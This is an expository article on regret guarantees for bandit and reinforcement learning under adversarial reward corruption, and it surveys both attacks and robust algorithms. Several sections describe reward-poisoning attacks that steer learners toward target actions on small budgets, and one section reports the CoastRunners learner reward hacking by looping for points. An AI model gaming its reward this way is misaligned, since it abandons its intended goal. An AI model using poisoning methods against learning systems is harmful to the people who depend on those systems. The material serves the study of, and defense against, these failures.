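# Regret guarantees when reward corruption adapts to the policy being learned

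## Bandits, regret and false rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Theorists prove guarantees, which are upper limits on how much reward a learner can lose while it finds out what works. They usually assume that, apart from random noise, the reward the learner receives is the one it ought to maximise. Corruption-robust learning theory allows for some false rewards and bounds the learner's loss in terms of how false they are in total.

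### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The learner has K actions and T rounds. In each round t it picks one action, a_t, and receives a reward between 0 and 1, drawn from a fixed distribution for that action. It does not know the distributions and never sees the rewards the other K − 1 actions would have given. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses the example of a doctor who treats patients one at a time and sees how each responds to the treatment prescribed, but not how that patient would have responded to another. The learner therefore has to split its rounds between exploring actions it knows little about and exploiting the one that looks best so far.

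Write μ(a) for the mean reward of action a and μ* for the largest of these means. The gap of an action, Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), is how much worse it is than the best one. The regret after T rounds is

R(T) = T·μ* − [μ(a_1) + μ(a_2) + … + μ(a_T)],

which is the sum of the gaps of the actions the learner chose. The means in this formula are means of true reward, the reward the learner ought to maximise. With honest rewards there is no other kind, but the distinction will soon matter.

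When there are very many actions, a learner cannot try them all, so it can do well only if the actions have something in common. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines a linear bandit as one in which every action a is a point in d-dimensional space with mean reward w·a, where w is a fixed vector that the learner does not know. Each reward gives the learner some information about w, and so about actions it has never tried. Regret bounds then depend on the dimension d, and the number of actions may be infinite. However, a false reward for one action distorts the estimate of w, and with it the estimated values of many other actions.

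In a Markov decision process (MDP), the learner's actions also affect which states it faces later. Each episode lasts H steps. At each step the learner is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state at every step, and its value is its average total reward per episode. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the learner used, summed over T episodes. A K-armed bandit is the special case with one state and one step, so any impossibility result for bandits also holds for MDPs in general. MDPs can also make rewards hard to find. In an example that Foster and Rakhlin call a combination lock, the learner has two actions at each step and earns a reward only after H correct choices in a row. A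 learner that picks at random needs on the order of 2^H episodes to see that reward once.

### What counts as learning

A learner whose regret grows in proportion to T has failed to learn, because its average regret per round never shrinks. A single misleading observation can cause this even when rewards are uncorrupted. Foster and Rakhlin consider two actions, one that always gives a reward of 1/2 and one that gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the learner tries each once and from then on always plays the action with the higher average. With probability 1/4, the second action gives 0 on its first trial. Its average is then 0, so the learner never plays it again and incurs an expected regret of 1/4 in every remaining round.

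In this theory, learning means that regret grows more slowly than T, and the normal rate is about √T because of sampling error. The average of n noisy rewards typically misses the true mean by about 1/√n, so a learner needs about 1/ε² trials of each of two actions to tell apart means that differ by ε. Slivkins derives a lower bound from this, using K actions that all have mean 1/2 except for one that is better by about ε. Finding the better action takes about 1/ε² trials of every action, and nearly all of these trials add about ε to the regret, for a total of about K/ε. If ε is about √(K/T), the search uses up all T rounds and the total is about √(KT). No algorithm can do better than this order on every problem. For three actions, √(KT) is about 173 over 10,000 rounds, or less than 0.02 per round, and about 1,730 over a million rounds, or less than 0.002 per round.

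That is the worst case. When the gaps stay fixed as T grows, good algorithms have far smaller regret, of order log T/Δ(a) for each inferior action.

### Elimination and exponential weights

Successive Elimination reaches both rates. For each action, the learner keeps the average reward and a confidence interval around it, which after n trials extends √(2 log T/n) to either side. The learner plays the remaining actions in turn and permanently drops an action once the top of its interval lies below the bottom of another's. With probability at least 1 − 2/T², all the intervals contain the true means throughout. In that case, the best action is never dropped, and an inferior action with gap Δ stays only while its interval overlaps the best action's, which lasts for at most about log T/Δ² trials. Each of these trials adds Δ to the regret, so the action adds at most about log T/Δ in total. Summing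 over the actions and allowing for the least favourable gaps gives a bound of about √(KT log T). The better-known UCB ("upper confidence bound") algorithm uses the same intervals and has the same bounds, but it drops no actions and always plays the one whose interval has the highest upper end.

Unlike both of these methods, EXP3 (short for exploration, exploitation and exponentiation) does not need each action's rewards to come from one unchanging distribution. It keeps a weight on every action and draws its action at random, with probabilities p(a) proportional to the weights. After each round it multiplies the weight of action a by exp(−η × estimated loss of a), where the loss is 1 minus the reward and η is a small step size. Because the learner sees the loss of only the action it played, EXP3 uses an importance-weighted estimate, which is the loss divided by p(a) for that action and zero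 for all the others. For example, if an action has probability 0.1 and loss 0.5, its estimate is 5 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5. The estimates are noisy but unbiased, and that is enough to bound expected regret by √(2KT ln K). *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares this bound with the case where the learner sees every action's loss; the factor √K comes from seeing only one. The bound holds for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance, with regret measured against the best single action on that same sequence.

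### Corruption

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced a model between rewards drawn from unchanging distributions and arbitrary reward sequences. One motivating case is click fraud, where most of the data are sound and a small part is hostile. An advertising platform learns which advertisements people click on, and one advertiser's bot keeps triggering a competitor's advertisement without ever clicking, so that the advertisement looks unpopular.

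In their model each round begins with the learner fixing its probabilities over the actions. Every action then gets an honest random reward, which an adversary may alter, and only after that does the learner draw its action and see the altered reward. The observed reward is thus the true reward plus noise plus corruption. If c_t(a) is the corruption of action a in round t, the total corruption is

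C∞ = max_a |c_1(a)| + max_a |c_2(a)| + … + max_a |c_T(a)|,

the largest change to any action in each round, added up over the rounds. A corruption budget is an upper limit on such a total. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, let the adversary wait until it has seen the action and count only changes to the actions taken, a difference in timing with large effects on what a learner can achieve.

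Total corruption of order log T is enough to make the regret of Successive Elimination linear in T. The learner bases its decisions on a short early phase, and Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can get the best action eliminated by corrupting only the first O(log T) rounds. The learner never tries that action again, so it cannot recover.

There is also a question of bookkeeping. Lykouris and colleagues count regret on observed rewards, whereas Wang and colleagues count it on the rewards before corruption. For a total like C∞ the two cannot be far apart. Over all T rounds, corruption can lower the observed total of the best fixed action by at most C∞, and it can raise the observed total of the learner's own choices by at most C∞. Regret is the first total minus the second, so

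true regret ≤ observed regret + 2C∞,

and the same argument run backwards gives the opposite inequality. (Regret in terms of means, as defined above, differs from regret in terms of the random rewards themselves by a further amount of order √T, hence "about" twice the corruption.)

EXP3 requires no assumptions about how its rewards are generated, which gives a first guarantee against corruption. If the corruption is fixed in advance, EXP3's expected true regret is at most √(2KT ln K) + 2C∞. The algorithm does not need C∞ as an input. Corruption does not change the bound's growth rate in T when C∞ is at most √T, but if C∞ grows in proportion to T, the bound is also linear in T and therefore uninformative.

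### Three actions

A small example shows what an empty bound can hide. A learner has three actions, and their corruption is the same in every round.

| Action | True mean | Observed mean | Gap | Corruption per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.85 |

Action 2 looks somewhat better than it is, but a learner that ranks actions by observed reward still places it below action 1, so the error does little harm. Action 3 is an exploitable action. Its observed reward is so far above its true reward that the learner ranks it first, although its true reward is the lowest of the three.

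If EXP3 runs on these actions for 10,000 rounds, its expected observed regret is at most √(2 · 3 · 10,000 · ln 3), or about 257. Each round of action 1 or 2 adds at least 0.25 to the observed regret, so the learner plays those actions in at most about 1,030 rounds on average. It plays action 3 in the remaining 8,970 or more, losing 0.6 of true reward each time. Its expected true regret is therefore at least about 5,380, out of the 7,000 that action 1 would have earned. This is consistent with the inequality above, because 2C∞ is 17,000 here. EXP3 still meets its guarantee, and a similar algorithm with lower observed regret would settle on action 3 sooner and lose more true reward.

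More data would not help either, because the learner's average for action 3 converges to 0.95 and its confidence in that value grows. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) stress that corruption is harder to handle than noise because the observed reward need not be an unbiased estimate of the true one.

### Reward hacking

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the best-known real case of this kind, a learner they trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players understand the aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough. The learner found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly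 knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and went the wrong way round the track, but still scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

The score is a proxy reward, a fixed and imperfect stand-in for the true reward. Everitt and colleagues describe the race as an MDP in which true and observed reward agree on most routes but differ in the loop, where the observed reward is high and the true reward is zero. Reward hacking means gaining observed reward through such exploitable actions while true reward stays low or falls. It can occur even when the learning algorithm works correctly. DeepMind (2020) explains that the points for hitting targets changed which policy was optimal, and the learner found that policy.

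The boat race fits the formula for corruption, observed reward minus true reward, but its corruption, unlike that of click fraud, depends on what the learner does. A fraudster can make only a limited number of false clicks, and it is reasonable to treat the total as independent of the learner. The false points in the lagoon were there from the start, without any tampering, and a boat steering at random would have collected few of them. The corruption in the learner's data grew as it learned to go to the lagoon more often. Everitt and colleagues proved that no learner can cope with unrestricted corruption, and they note that even the natural assumption of a small error in every state fails in a case like this one. A bound such as √T + C treats C as given, which leaves open what it guarantees when C depends on the learner's behavior.

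## What the corrupting party can see before it acts

Researchers use the term "adversary" for whoever or whatever changes the rewards, even when no harm is intended. The damage a given amount of corruption can do depends on what the adversary knows when it changes a reward, above all whether it knows which action the learner has taken.

### Three levels of adaptivity

The least adaptive adversary chooses c_t(a), the corruption of action a in round t, for every action and every round before the first round begins. It may know the learner's algorithm, but it can't change the corruption in response to what happens during play. The three-action example above uses this kind of adversary.

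Weak corruption can also depend on the past. At the start of round t, the adversary looks at all earlier actions and rewards and chooses c_t(a) for every action a, before the learner draws its action a_t. This is the model of Lykouris and colleagues, in which the adversary also knows the learner's current action probabilities. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) point out that the total corruption is then random, because the adversary responds to the learner's random choices, so their regret bound uses the total that actually occurs.

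With strong corruption, the adversary chooses a single number after the learner draws a_t: the corruption of that action's reward. In some versions, it also sees the uncorrupted reward first. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) uses this version.

The names for these adversaries vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call an adversary weak if it fixes everything in advance, medium if it moves just before the action, and strong if it moves after the action. They call the medium adversary's interference "corruption" and the strong adversary's "attacks". Di and Gu use "weak" for any adversary that commits before the action is drawn, and "weak" has that meaning from here on.

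### Two ways of counting

Whereas C∞, the total for weak corruption, adds up the largest corruption in each round, the total for strong corruption includes only the actions the learner took:

C = |c_1(a_1)| + |c_2(a_2)| + … + |c_T(a_T)|.

C is never larger than C∞ and can be far smaller. In the three-action example, C∞ is 8,500 over 10,000 rounds whatever the learner does. C is 0 for a learner that always plays action 1 and 8,500 for one that always plays action 3.

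These definitions seem to differ both in what the adversary sees and in how the theorist totals the corruption. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, argue that these two differences are the same. In one description, the adversary picks one corruption value per round, either before or after it sees the action. In the other, it always moves first and picks a value for every action, and the theorist measures the total as either C∞ or C.

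Take a strong adversary in the first description. It follows some rule f that turns the history and the learner's action into a corruption. At the start of round t the history is already settled, so the adversary can work out f(history, a) for every action a and write the results down as a list. Once the learner draws a_t, the entry for a_t is exactly what the adversary would have chosen after looking. The learner receives the same rewards either way, and the entries for the actions taken add up to the same C. Conversely, a strong adversary can carry out any list written beforehand by reading off the entry for the action it sees. (If it also sees the honest reward, the list needs an entry for every combination of action and reward, but the argument does not change.)

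In the first description, a weak adversary has to set the size of the corruption without knowing the action. The size must therefore be at least as large as every entry on the list, so the smallest it can be is the largest entry. Summing these largest entries over the rounds gives C∞.

So the only advantage a strong adversary gains by moving later is that C counts one entry of its corruption instead of the largest. This matters for reward hacking, where often nobody is reacting to the learner. In CoastRunners, the false points were corruption fixed in advance, and C measures how many of them the boat collected. A theorem that bounds regret in terms of C already covers a fixed, flawed reward, although it is useful only if C stays small.

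### Paying only when the learner plays the action

Suppose a learner chooses between two actions over 10,000 rounds. Action 1 has a true mean reward of 0.7 and action 2 has 0.5, and the adversary wants to hide the better action by setting its observed reward to 0. A weak adversary does not know when the learner will play action 1, so it has to change that action's reward in every round, and C∞ is about 7,000. If it instead lowers the reward by just over 0.2 per round, the least that makes action 1 look worse than action 2, C∞ is still more than 2,000.

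A strong adversary corrupts rewards only in the rounds in which the learner plays action 1, and these are few because the corruption soon leads the learner to avoid that action. If the learner is EXP3, its expected observed regret is at most √(2 · 2 · 10,000 · ln 2), or about 167. Each play of action 1 adds 0.5 to this regret on average, so the learner plays action 1 at most about 333 times. The adversary changes the reward by 0.7 per play, so the total corruption is at most about 233. That much corruption makes the learner lose 0.2 of true reward in each of the other 9,667 or more rounds, a total of at least 1,930.

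Ma and Zhou (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, proved a general version of this for any algorithm whose regret is of order T^α on arbitrary reward sequences, with α at least 1/2 and below 1. To make the learner play a target action, the adversary gives every other action the lowest possible reward and leaves the target's reward alone. If the target's uncorrupted reward is always at least ρ above that minimum, the total change to the rewards the learner receives is at most of order T^α/ρ. Without this condition, the adversary sometimes has to raise the target's reward a little too, and the total change is of order T^((1+α)/2), which is T^(3/4) for EXP3. In both cases, the learner plays the target in all but a vanishing share of the rounds.

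This adversary decides how to alter the rewards before play begins and never adjusts to the learner. Its attack requires little corruption only because of how corruption is counted, as the equivalence argument would suggest. The amount required also falls as α falls, because a learner with lower regret abandons the hidden action sooner.

### What randomising protects against

EXP3 divides each observed loss by the probability of the action it played. If that probability is 0.01, a corruption of 1 in a round when the learner draws the action shifts the estimate by 100. A weak adversary must commit to the corruption before the draw, and the learner draws something else 99 times out of 100, so a corruption of 1 shifts the estimate by only 1 on average. A strong adversary can corrupt only the rounds in which the learner draws the rare action. Over 10,000 rounds that happens about 100 times, so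 a budget of 100 shifts the summed estimates by 10,000. A weak adversary would need a budget of 10,000 to do as much. Di and Gu argue that importance-weighted estimates fail under strong corruption because dividing by the probability amplifies the corruption in this way.

Plain averages behave similarly, as a step in Gupta and colleagues' proof shows. Their learner works in phases, and in a phase of N rounds it draws action a with a constant probability n/N, so it plays a about n times. If the corruption in the phase totals C_m, then on average at most a fraction n/N of it enters the data for a. Dividing by the n plays gives a shift in the average of at most C_m/N, however rarely the learner plays the action. With 10,000 rounds, 100 expected plays and a total corruption of 50, the shift is at most 0.005. The bound that holds with high probability is twice C_m/N plus sampling error. The proof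 requires the corruption in each round to be independent of that round's draw. A strong adversary violates this condition and can shift the average by 0.5 by placing all 50 units on the 100 plays.

Lykouris and colleagues use the same dilution on a larger scale. Their learner runs several copies of an elimination algorithm in parallel and randomly picks one to act in each round. A copy picked with probability p receives on average only a fraction p of the corruption, so a copy that acts rarely enough learns from almost uncorrupted data.

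A deterministic learner has no such protection, even against weak corruption. Successive Elimination and UCB compute their next action from the history, and an adversary that knows the algorithm can do the same computation. At the start of round t it works out a_t and corrupts only that action. The largest corruption in the round is then the corruption of the action taken, so C∞ equals C. Any lower bound for strong corruption therefore also applies to deterministic learners under weak corruption. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that no deterministic algorithm for linear bandits can match the best dependence on C∞ that randomised ones achieve. How an algorithm randomises also matters. Earlier elimination algorithms for linear bandits specified only how many times to play each action in a phase, which allows a predictable order. Liu and colleagues instead draw the action from a fixed distribution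 in every round.

Under strong corruption, the adversary acts after the learner draws its action, so choosing actions unpredictably does not protect the learner. A learner can still randomise, but it needs another way to limit how much a single observation can change its estimates. Di and Gu's algorithm draws its actions at random and limits this influence with a "radius" for each action instead of the inverse probability.

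### Steering bandit algorithms on a small budget

Research on attacks studies how little corruption an adversary needs to achieve its goal. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) is motivated by large recommendation systems, in which separate modules choose the action, collect the reward and update the policy. An intruder between two modules sees both the action and the honest reward and can alter the reward before the learner receives it, which is strong corruption. The intruder wants the learner to play an inferior target action almost all the time.

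An adversary that knows the true means can simply wait until the learner plays an action other than the target, then subtract just enough from the reward to bring that action's mean slightly below the target's. It leaves the target's rewards unchanged. To the learner, this looks like an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best action. If the learner's regret on such problems is of order log T, it plays the other actions only about log T times, so the total amount the adversary subtracts is also of order log T.

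Jun and colleagues showed that the adversary can do nearly as well without knowing the means. It keeps its own averages of the uncorrupted rewards, with confidence intervals, and subtracts enough to allow for its uncertainty. They analysed this attack on UCB and on ε-greedy, which plays the action with the highest average except in occasional rounds, when it picks at random. If the random picks become rarer in proportion to 1/t, attacking ε-greedy takes total corruption of order log T. Their theorem for UCB can be applied to two actions whose means differ by 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, over 100,000 rounds. With probability at least 95 percent, the adversary can use total corruption of at most about 138 to make UCB play the worse action in all but about 106 rounds, so the learner loses nearly 99,900 in true reward.

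Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, removed the need for the attacker to know the learner's algorithm. Their attack works against any learner whose regret on uncorrupted rewards is of order log T, and the total corruption it uses is also of order log T. In simulations with two actions and 100,000 rounds, it used slightly more corruption than the attack Jun and colleagues designed for ε-greedy and much more than the one they designed for UCB. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives another attack on UCB and the first lower bound on the corruption an attack needs. The attack matches this bound up to factors of log log T. The paper suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than randomised algorithms such as ε-greedy.

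Liu and Shroff also studied a learner that updates only once per batch, so the adversary can see the whole batch before editing the stored rewards. They ran 1,000 trials with five actions and batches of 1,000 rounds, and the target was always the worst action. Every attack succeeded. The changes were less than 10 percent of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 2 percent for UCB and 5 percent for Thompson sampling, which picks actions by drawing from its current beliefs about their means.

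Liu and Shroff's conclusion that no good bandit algorithm is robust to attacks of this kind holds for learners that have logarithmic regret on uncorrupted rewards and make no allowance for corruption. A learner given the adversary's budget can widen its confidence intervals to account for it, as Wang and colleagues show, and the adversary then needs far more than log T of corruption to mislead it.

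All of these attacks need little corruption because they make good actions look bad. The adversary could instead make the target look good, but Jun and colleagues note that it would then have to corrupt the reward every time the learner plays the target. In a successful attack the learner plays the target in nearly every round, so the total corruption would be linear in T. Reward hacking resembles this second method, since every play of an exploitable action adds corruption. The logarithmic budgets in the attack literature therefore don't indicate how much corruption a reward-hacking learner faces.

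### Reward poisoning in reinforcement learning

In an MDP the adversary can also influence which states the learner visits. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) studies attacks on Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run rewards for each state and action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight in these estimates by γ. As in ε-greedy, the learner mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. The adversary wants the learner to adopt a target policy. It has no overall budget, but it can change each reward by at most B.

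The attack must fail if B is small enough. Whatever the adversary does, the estimates end up within B/(1 − γ) of their true values, so the learner still finds the optimal policy if the best action in every state leads the second best by more than 2B/(1 − γ). Large gaps between good and bad actions therefore protect the learner, and Zhang and colleagues recommend designing rewards with this in mind.

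Above a second, higher threshold the adversary can always succeed, even with what Zhang and colleagues call a non-adaptive attack. This is a fixed, false reward function, in which the change to the reward depends only on the state, the action and the next state. Their adaptive attack also uses the learner's current table. (Both attacks depend on the current action, so both are strong corruption in the sense used here.) With a non-adaptive attack, the adversary has to wait until random exploration brings the learner to the states that matter, which can take a number of steps exponential in the number of states. With the adaptive attack, the adversary leads the learner to those states. It first rewards moves towards the most distant target state, changes the learner's choice there to the one it wants, and then turns to the next target state. In grid-like environments with few target states,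 this takes only polynomially many steps, provided that B is large.

Zhang and colleagues count the steps during which the learner does not yet follow the target policy, rather than the total corruption. On a chain of five states, the non-adaptive attack needed 9,430 of these steps on average and the adaptive one 30.4, but the non-adaptive attack had a limit of B = 0.2 and the adaptive one B = 1. A fairer test gave all attacks a limit of B = 2 on chains of 3 to 12 states. The steps needed grew exponentially with chain length for the best non-adaptive attack they could find, and only linearly for the adaptive ones. On the five-state chain with B = 0.1, adaptive attacks were no better than non-adaptive ones. The theory's exponential figure is an upper bound for one particular attack, so the evidence that fixed false rewards are inherently slow comes mostly from these experiments.

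*Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares attacks on learners that use neural networks, under the same limit on total corruption. Its "adaptive target attack" did much better than a greedy attack.

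## Regret bounds when the total corruption is known

A learner that knows an upper limit C on the total corruption can defend against the attacks described above by working out how far corruption could have shifted each of its estimates and ignoring any smaller differences. All the algorithms below take C as an input, and doing without it weakens the regret guarantee. The limit must hold whatever the learner does, which is a strong requirement when every play of an exploitable action adds to the total.

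### Wider confidence intervals

Under strong corruption, the adversary may spend its entire budget on a single action. Even then, the action's average after N plays is off by at most C/N, because the corruptions add up to at most C and the learner divides by N. Wang and colleagues build this allowance into Successive Elimination. In their algorithm, SE-WR (successive elimination with wide confidence radius), the confidence interval around each average extends to either side by

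radius = √(log(2KT/δ)/N) + C/N,

where δ is the probability of failure the learner accepts. The first term allows for noise and the second for corruption. SE-WR drops an action once its average is more than two radii below the highest average.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true means, so the best action survives. An inferior action with gap Δ goes by the time the radius has shrunk to Δ/4, because its average is then at least Δ/2, or two radii, below that of the best action. The noise term falls to Δ/8 after 64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ² plays, and the corruption term falls to Δ/8 after 8C/Δ plays. The sum of these two numbers of plays is therefore enough. Each play costs Δ, so the action adds at most

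64·log(2KT/δ)/Δ + 8C

to the regret. The gap cancels out of the corruption term, and the K actions together add a term of order KC. The earlier analysis by Lykouris and colleagues allowed for about C/Δ² plays, which left a cost of C/Δ per action. For a gap of 0.01 and C = 1,000, that is 100,000 per action instead of 1,000, leaving constants aside.

When some gaps are tiny, the noise term log T/Δ becomes very large. Wang and colleagues therefore add a stopping rule: after about log T/ε² + C/ε plays of each action, the learner stops eliminating and plays the survivors equally often. The survivors have gaps of at most about ε, so they cost at most about εT over the remaining rounds. The total is of order K·log T/ε + KC + εT, and choosing ε = √(K·log T/T) gives

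√(KT log T) + KC.

SE-WR is easy to run, since it stores only a count and an average for each action.

### Why strong corruption costs KC

No algorithm can avoid the KC term, even when given C. Wang and colleagues prove this with K noiseless problems. In problem k, action k gives a fixed reward and all the others give 0. If the fixed reward is 1, the adversary can change it to 0 the first C times the learner plays action k.

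Suppose K = 10 and C = 1,000. In the first 5,000 rounds, the learner can play at most four actions more than 1,000 times each, so at least six actions have been played 1,000 times or fewer. If the good action is one of these six, the learner has seen only zeros and has lost at least 4,000 in true reward by playing worthless actions. If the good action is picked at random, this happens with probability at least 60 percent. In general, the loss is about C(K/2 − 1), which is of order KC.

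A weak adversary uses up budget in every round, so a budget of 1,000 hides the action for only 1,000 rounds. The corruption term C∞ is then no longer multiplied by K, as in EXP3's bound of about √(KT) + C∞ for corruption fixed in advance. A loss of order C∞ is still unavoidable. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard argument, in which the adversary sets all rewards to zero until its budget runs out, so the learner can only guess until then.

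### The bounds over a million rounds

With K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, √(KT) is 3,162. Without constants and logarithms, the two bounds are as follows.

| Total corruption | Weak: √(KT) + C∞ | Strong: √(KT) + KC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3,262 | 4,162 |
| 1,000 | 4,162 | 13,162 |
| 100,000 | 103,162 | 1,003,162 |

The learner can lose at most 1 per round, so a bound of a million or more is vacuous. The strong bound reaches a million when C = T/K = 100,000, while the weak bound still limits the loss to about a tenth of the maximum. Below C = √(T/K) ≈ 316, strong corruption adds less to the bound than sampling error does. Constants weaken the guarantee. In the proof for SE-WR, each of the nine inferior actions can add 8C, and the total of 72C exceeds a million once C is about 13,900.

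The elimination rule shows how the guarantee fails. If observed rewards stay between 0 and 1, two averages can differ by at most 1. SE-WR therefore has to play every action more than 2C times, bringing 2C/N below 1, before it can eliminate any. With C = 1,000, this takes over 20,000 rounds. With C = 50,000, it would take over a million, so the learner plays all ten actions equally often until the last round, however bad some of them look. This happens even if no corruption occurs, because the delay depends only on the corruption budget the learner allows for.

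### Linear bandits and optimal designs

In a linear bandit, where action a has mean reward w·a, how far a false reward shifts the estimates depends on which actions the learner has been playing. Liu and colleagues control the shift with an optimal design, a statistician's term for a way of distributing measurements so that the least certain estimate is as accurate as possible. For a distribution p over actions, let G be the average of the d-by-d matrix aaᵀ when a is drawn from p. The design they use satisfies

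aᵀG⁻¹a ≤ d for every action a.

If the learner draws m actions from such a design, the noise in its estimate of any action's reward is of order √(d/m), however many actions there are.

Their algorithm, randomised phased elimination, works in phases that double in length. In a phase of m rounds, the learner draws each action independently from an optimal design over the remaining actions. At the end of the phase it estimates w from that phase's rewards alone. It then drops every action whose estimated reward falls short of the highest estimate by more than

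8·√(d·log(nT/δ)/m) + 2Z/m,

where n is the number of actions. Z is the allowance for corruption, which is dC for strong corruption and √d·C∞ for weak corruption.

These two values follow from the design. If the adversary adds c to the reward for action a, the estimate for another action b moves by c·bᵀG⁻¹a/m. The factor bᵀG⁻¹a is at most d in absolute value. A strong adversary can wait for the plays in which it is largest, so the learner has to allow for a shift of dC/m. A weak adversary commits before the draw, so the expected shift depends on the factor's average size. The average of its square is bᵀG⁻¹b, which is at most d, so its average size is at most √d and the expected shift is at most √d·C∞/m.

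An action that survives a phase of m rounds has a gap of at most about √(d·log(nT/δ)/m) + Z/m. The next phase lasts 2m rounds, so corruption adds regret of order Z in each phase, and there are only about log T phases. Up to logarithms, the total regret is

d√T + dC for strong corruption, and d√T + √d·C∞ for weak corruption.

When there are few actions, √(dT·log n) replaces d√T. For d = 10 and a million rounds, d√T is 10,000. A total corruption of 1,000 adds another 10,000 to the bound if the corruption is strong and about 3,200 if it is weak. A total corruption of 100,000 makes the bound for strong corruption vacuous and adds about 316,000 to the bound for weak corruption.

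Bogunovic and colleagues proved that the term dC is unavoidable. They use d orthogonal actions, so the reward for one gives no information about the others. The linear bandit is then an ordinary bandit with K = d, and the adversary can hide the good action as in the argument for KC. Their algorithm, an earlier form of phased elimination, had a corruption term of d^(3/2)·C, which is √d times the lower bound. For weak corruption, Liu and colleagues cite an earlier lower bound that matches their term √d·C∞.

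Phased elimination is computationally efficient when the learner can list its actions. A polynomial-time method finds a nearly optimal design, and Bogunovic and colleagues note that this design uses only about d·log log d different actions. If there are infinitely many actions, the learner can use a fine grid of them, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

### Giving less weight to uncertain observations

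Elimination needs a fixed set of actions. In a linear contextual bandit, the available actions change from round to round, as when each visitor to a website can see a different selection of articles. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Zhao, Zhou and Gu, 2021) points out that elimination therefore does not apply. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) solves this problem with a learner that keeps all actions and data but gives some observations less weight.

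Let Σ be the weighted sum of the matrices aaᵀ over all past plays, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The learner's uncertainty about action a is measured by u(a) = √(aᵀΣ⁻¹a), which is large if few earlier plays pointed in a similar direction. An observation gets weight 1 if u(a) is at most a threshold α, and weight α/u(a) otherwise. The learner fits w to the weighted data by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients. It then plays the action with the highest estimated reward plus β·u(a), an optimistic estimate like the one used in UCB.

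The weights limit the effect of each false reward. Relative to the uncertainty u, a corruption c moves the estimates by at most its weight times u(a)·|c|, which is never more than α|c|. The total shift is therefore at most αC, so a β of order √d + αC is enough.

Without the weights, the shift could be of order C. Regret is of order β·√(dT), so it would then include a term C·√(dT), which is more than three million when d = 10, C = 1,000 and T is one million rounds. With the weights, setting α = √d/C makes αC equal to √d, which is no more than the usual allowance for noise.

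The drawback is slower learning in directions the learner has rarely explored. The rounds with reduced weight add regret of about βd/α, which comes to dC. The total regret is d√T + dC, which matches the bound for phased elimination under strong corruption but also holds when the action set can change every round.

He and colleagues' method is also computationally efficient for finite action sets, since each round requires only updating the regression and scoring each available action. However, the method is deterministic, so it cannot achieve the smaller term √d·C∞ under weak corruption.

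### When the reward vector changes as well

So far w has been fixed. In an adversarial linear bandit, an adversary chooses a new vector w_t in every round, and regret compares the learner with the single action that would have done best over all rounds. Corruption comes on top of this and cannot be treated as part of w_t, because a strong adversary chooses it after seeing the action and because it need not be linear in the action.

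The learner now has to randomise, because an adversary that can predict its action can make that action bad. Standard algorithms for this problem divide by sampling probabilities, so they are as vulnerable to strong corruption as EXP3. Liu and colleagues achieved regret of √(d³T) + dC and left open whether d√T + dC was possible. Di and Gu proved in October 2026 that it is.

CRW-FTRL is a "follow the regularised leader" algorithm. In each round, the learner chooses the distribution over actions that maximises total estimated reward minus a penalty, and the penalty keeps the distribution from concentrating too quickly. EXP3 is the special case in which the penalty is based on entropy.

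CRW-FTRL gives each action i a radius r_i, which is at least 1 and never decreases. When the learner draws an action, the algorithm divides that observation's influence by that action's radius. It adjusts the rest of the formula so that the estimates remain unbiased when there is no corruption. A corruption c can then shift the estimate for action i by at most 3|c|·r_i, whichever action the learner drew. Over the whole run, the shift is at most 3C times the final radius of i.

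The radius of a rarely played action can still be large, but because the radius is known, the learner can compensate in advance for the worst possible damage. The penalty contains a bonus for each action, equal to its radius times 3C plus an allowance for noise. If the adversary has made a good action look bad, this bonus is large enough to cancel the effect. Large radii also add regret, because they give bonuses to actions that don't warrant them. The algorithm therefore chooses the radii and the probabilities together in each round, which keeps the total regret from the growing bonuses to order d·log(dT) times C.

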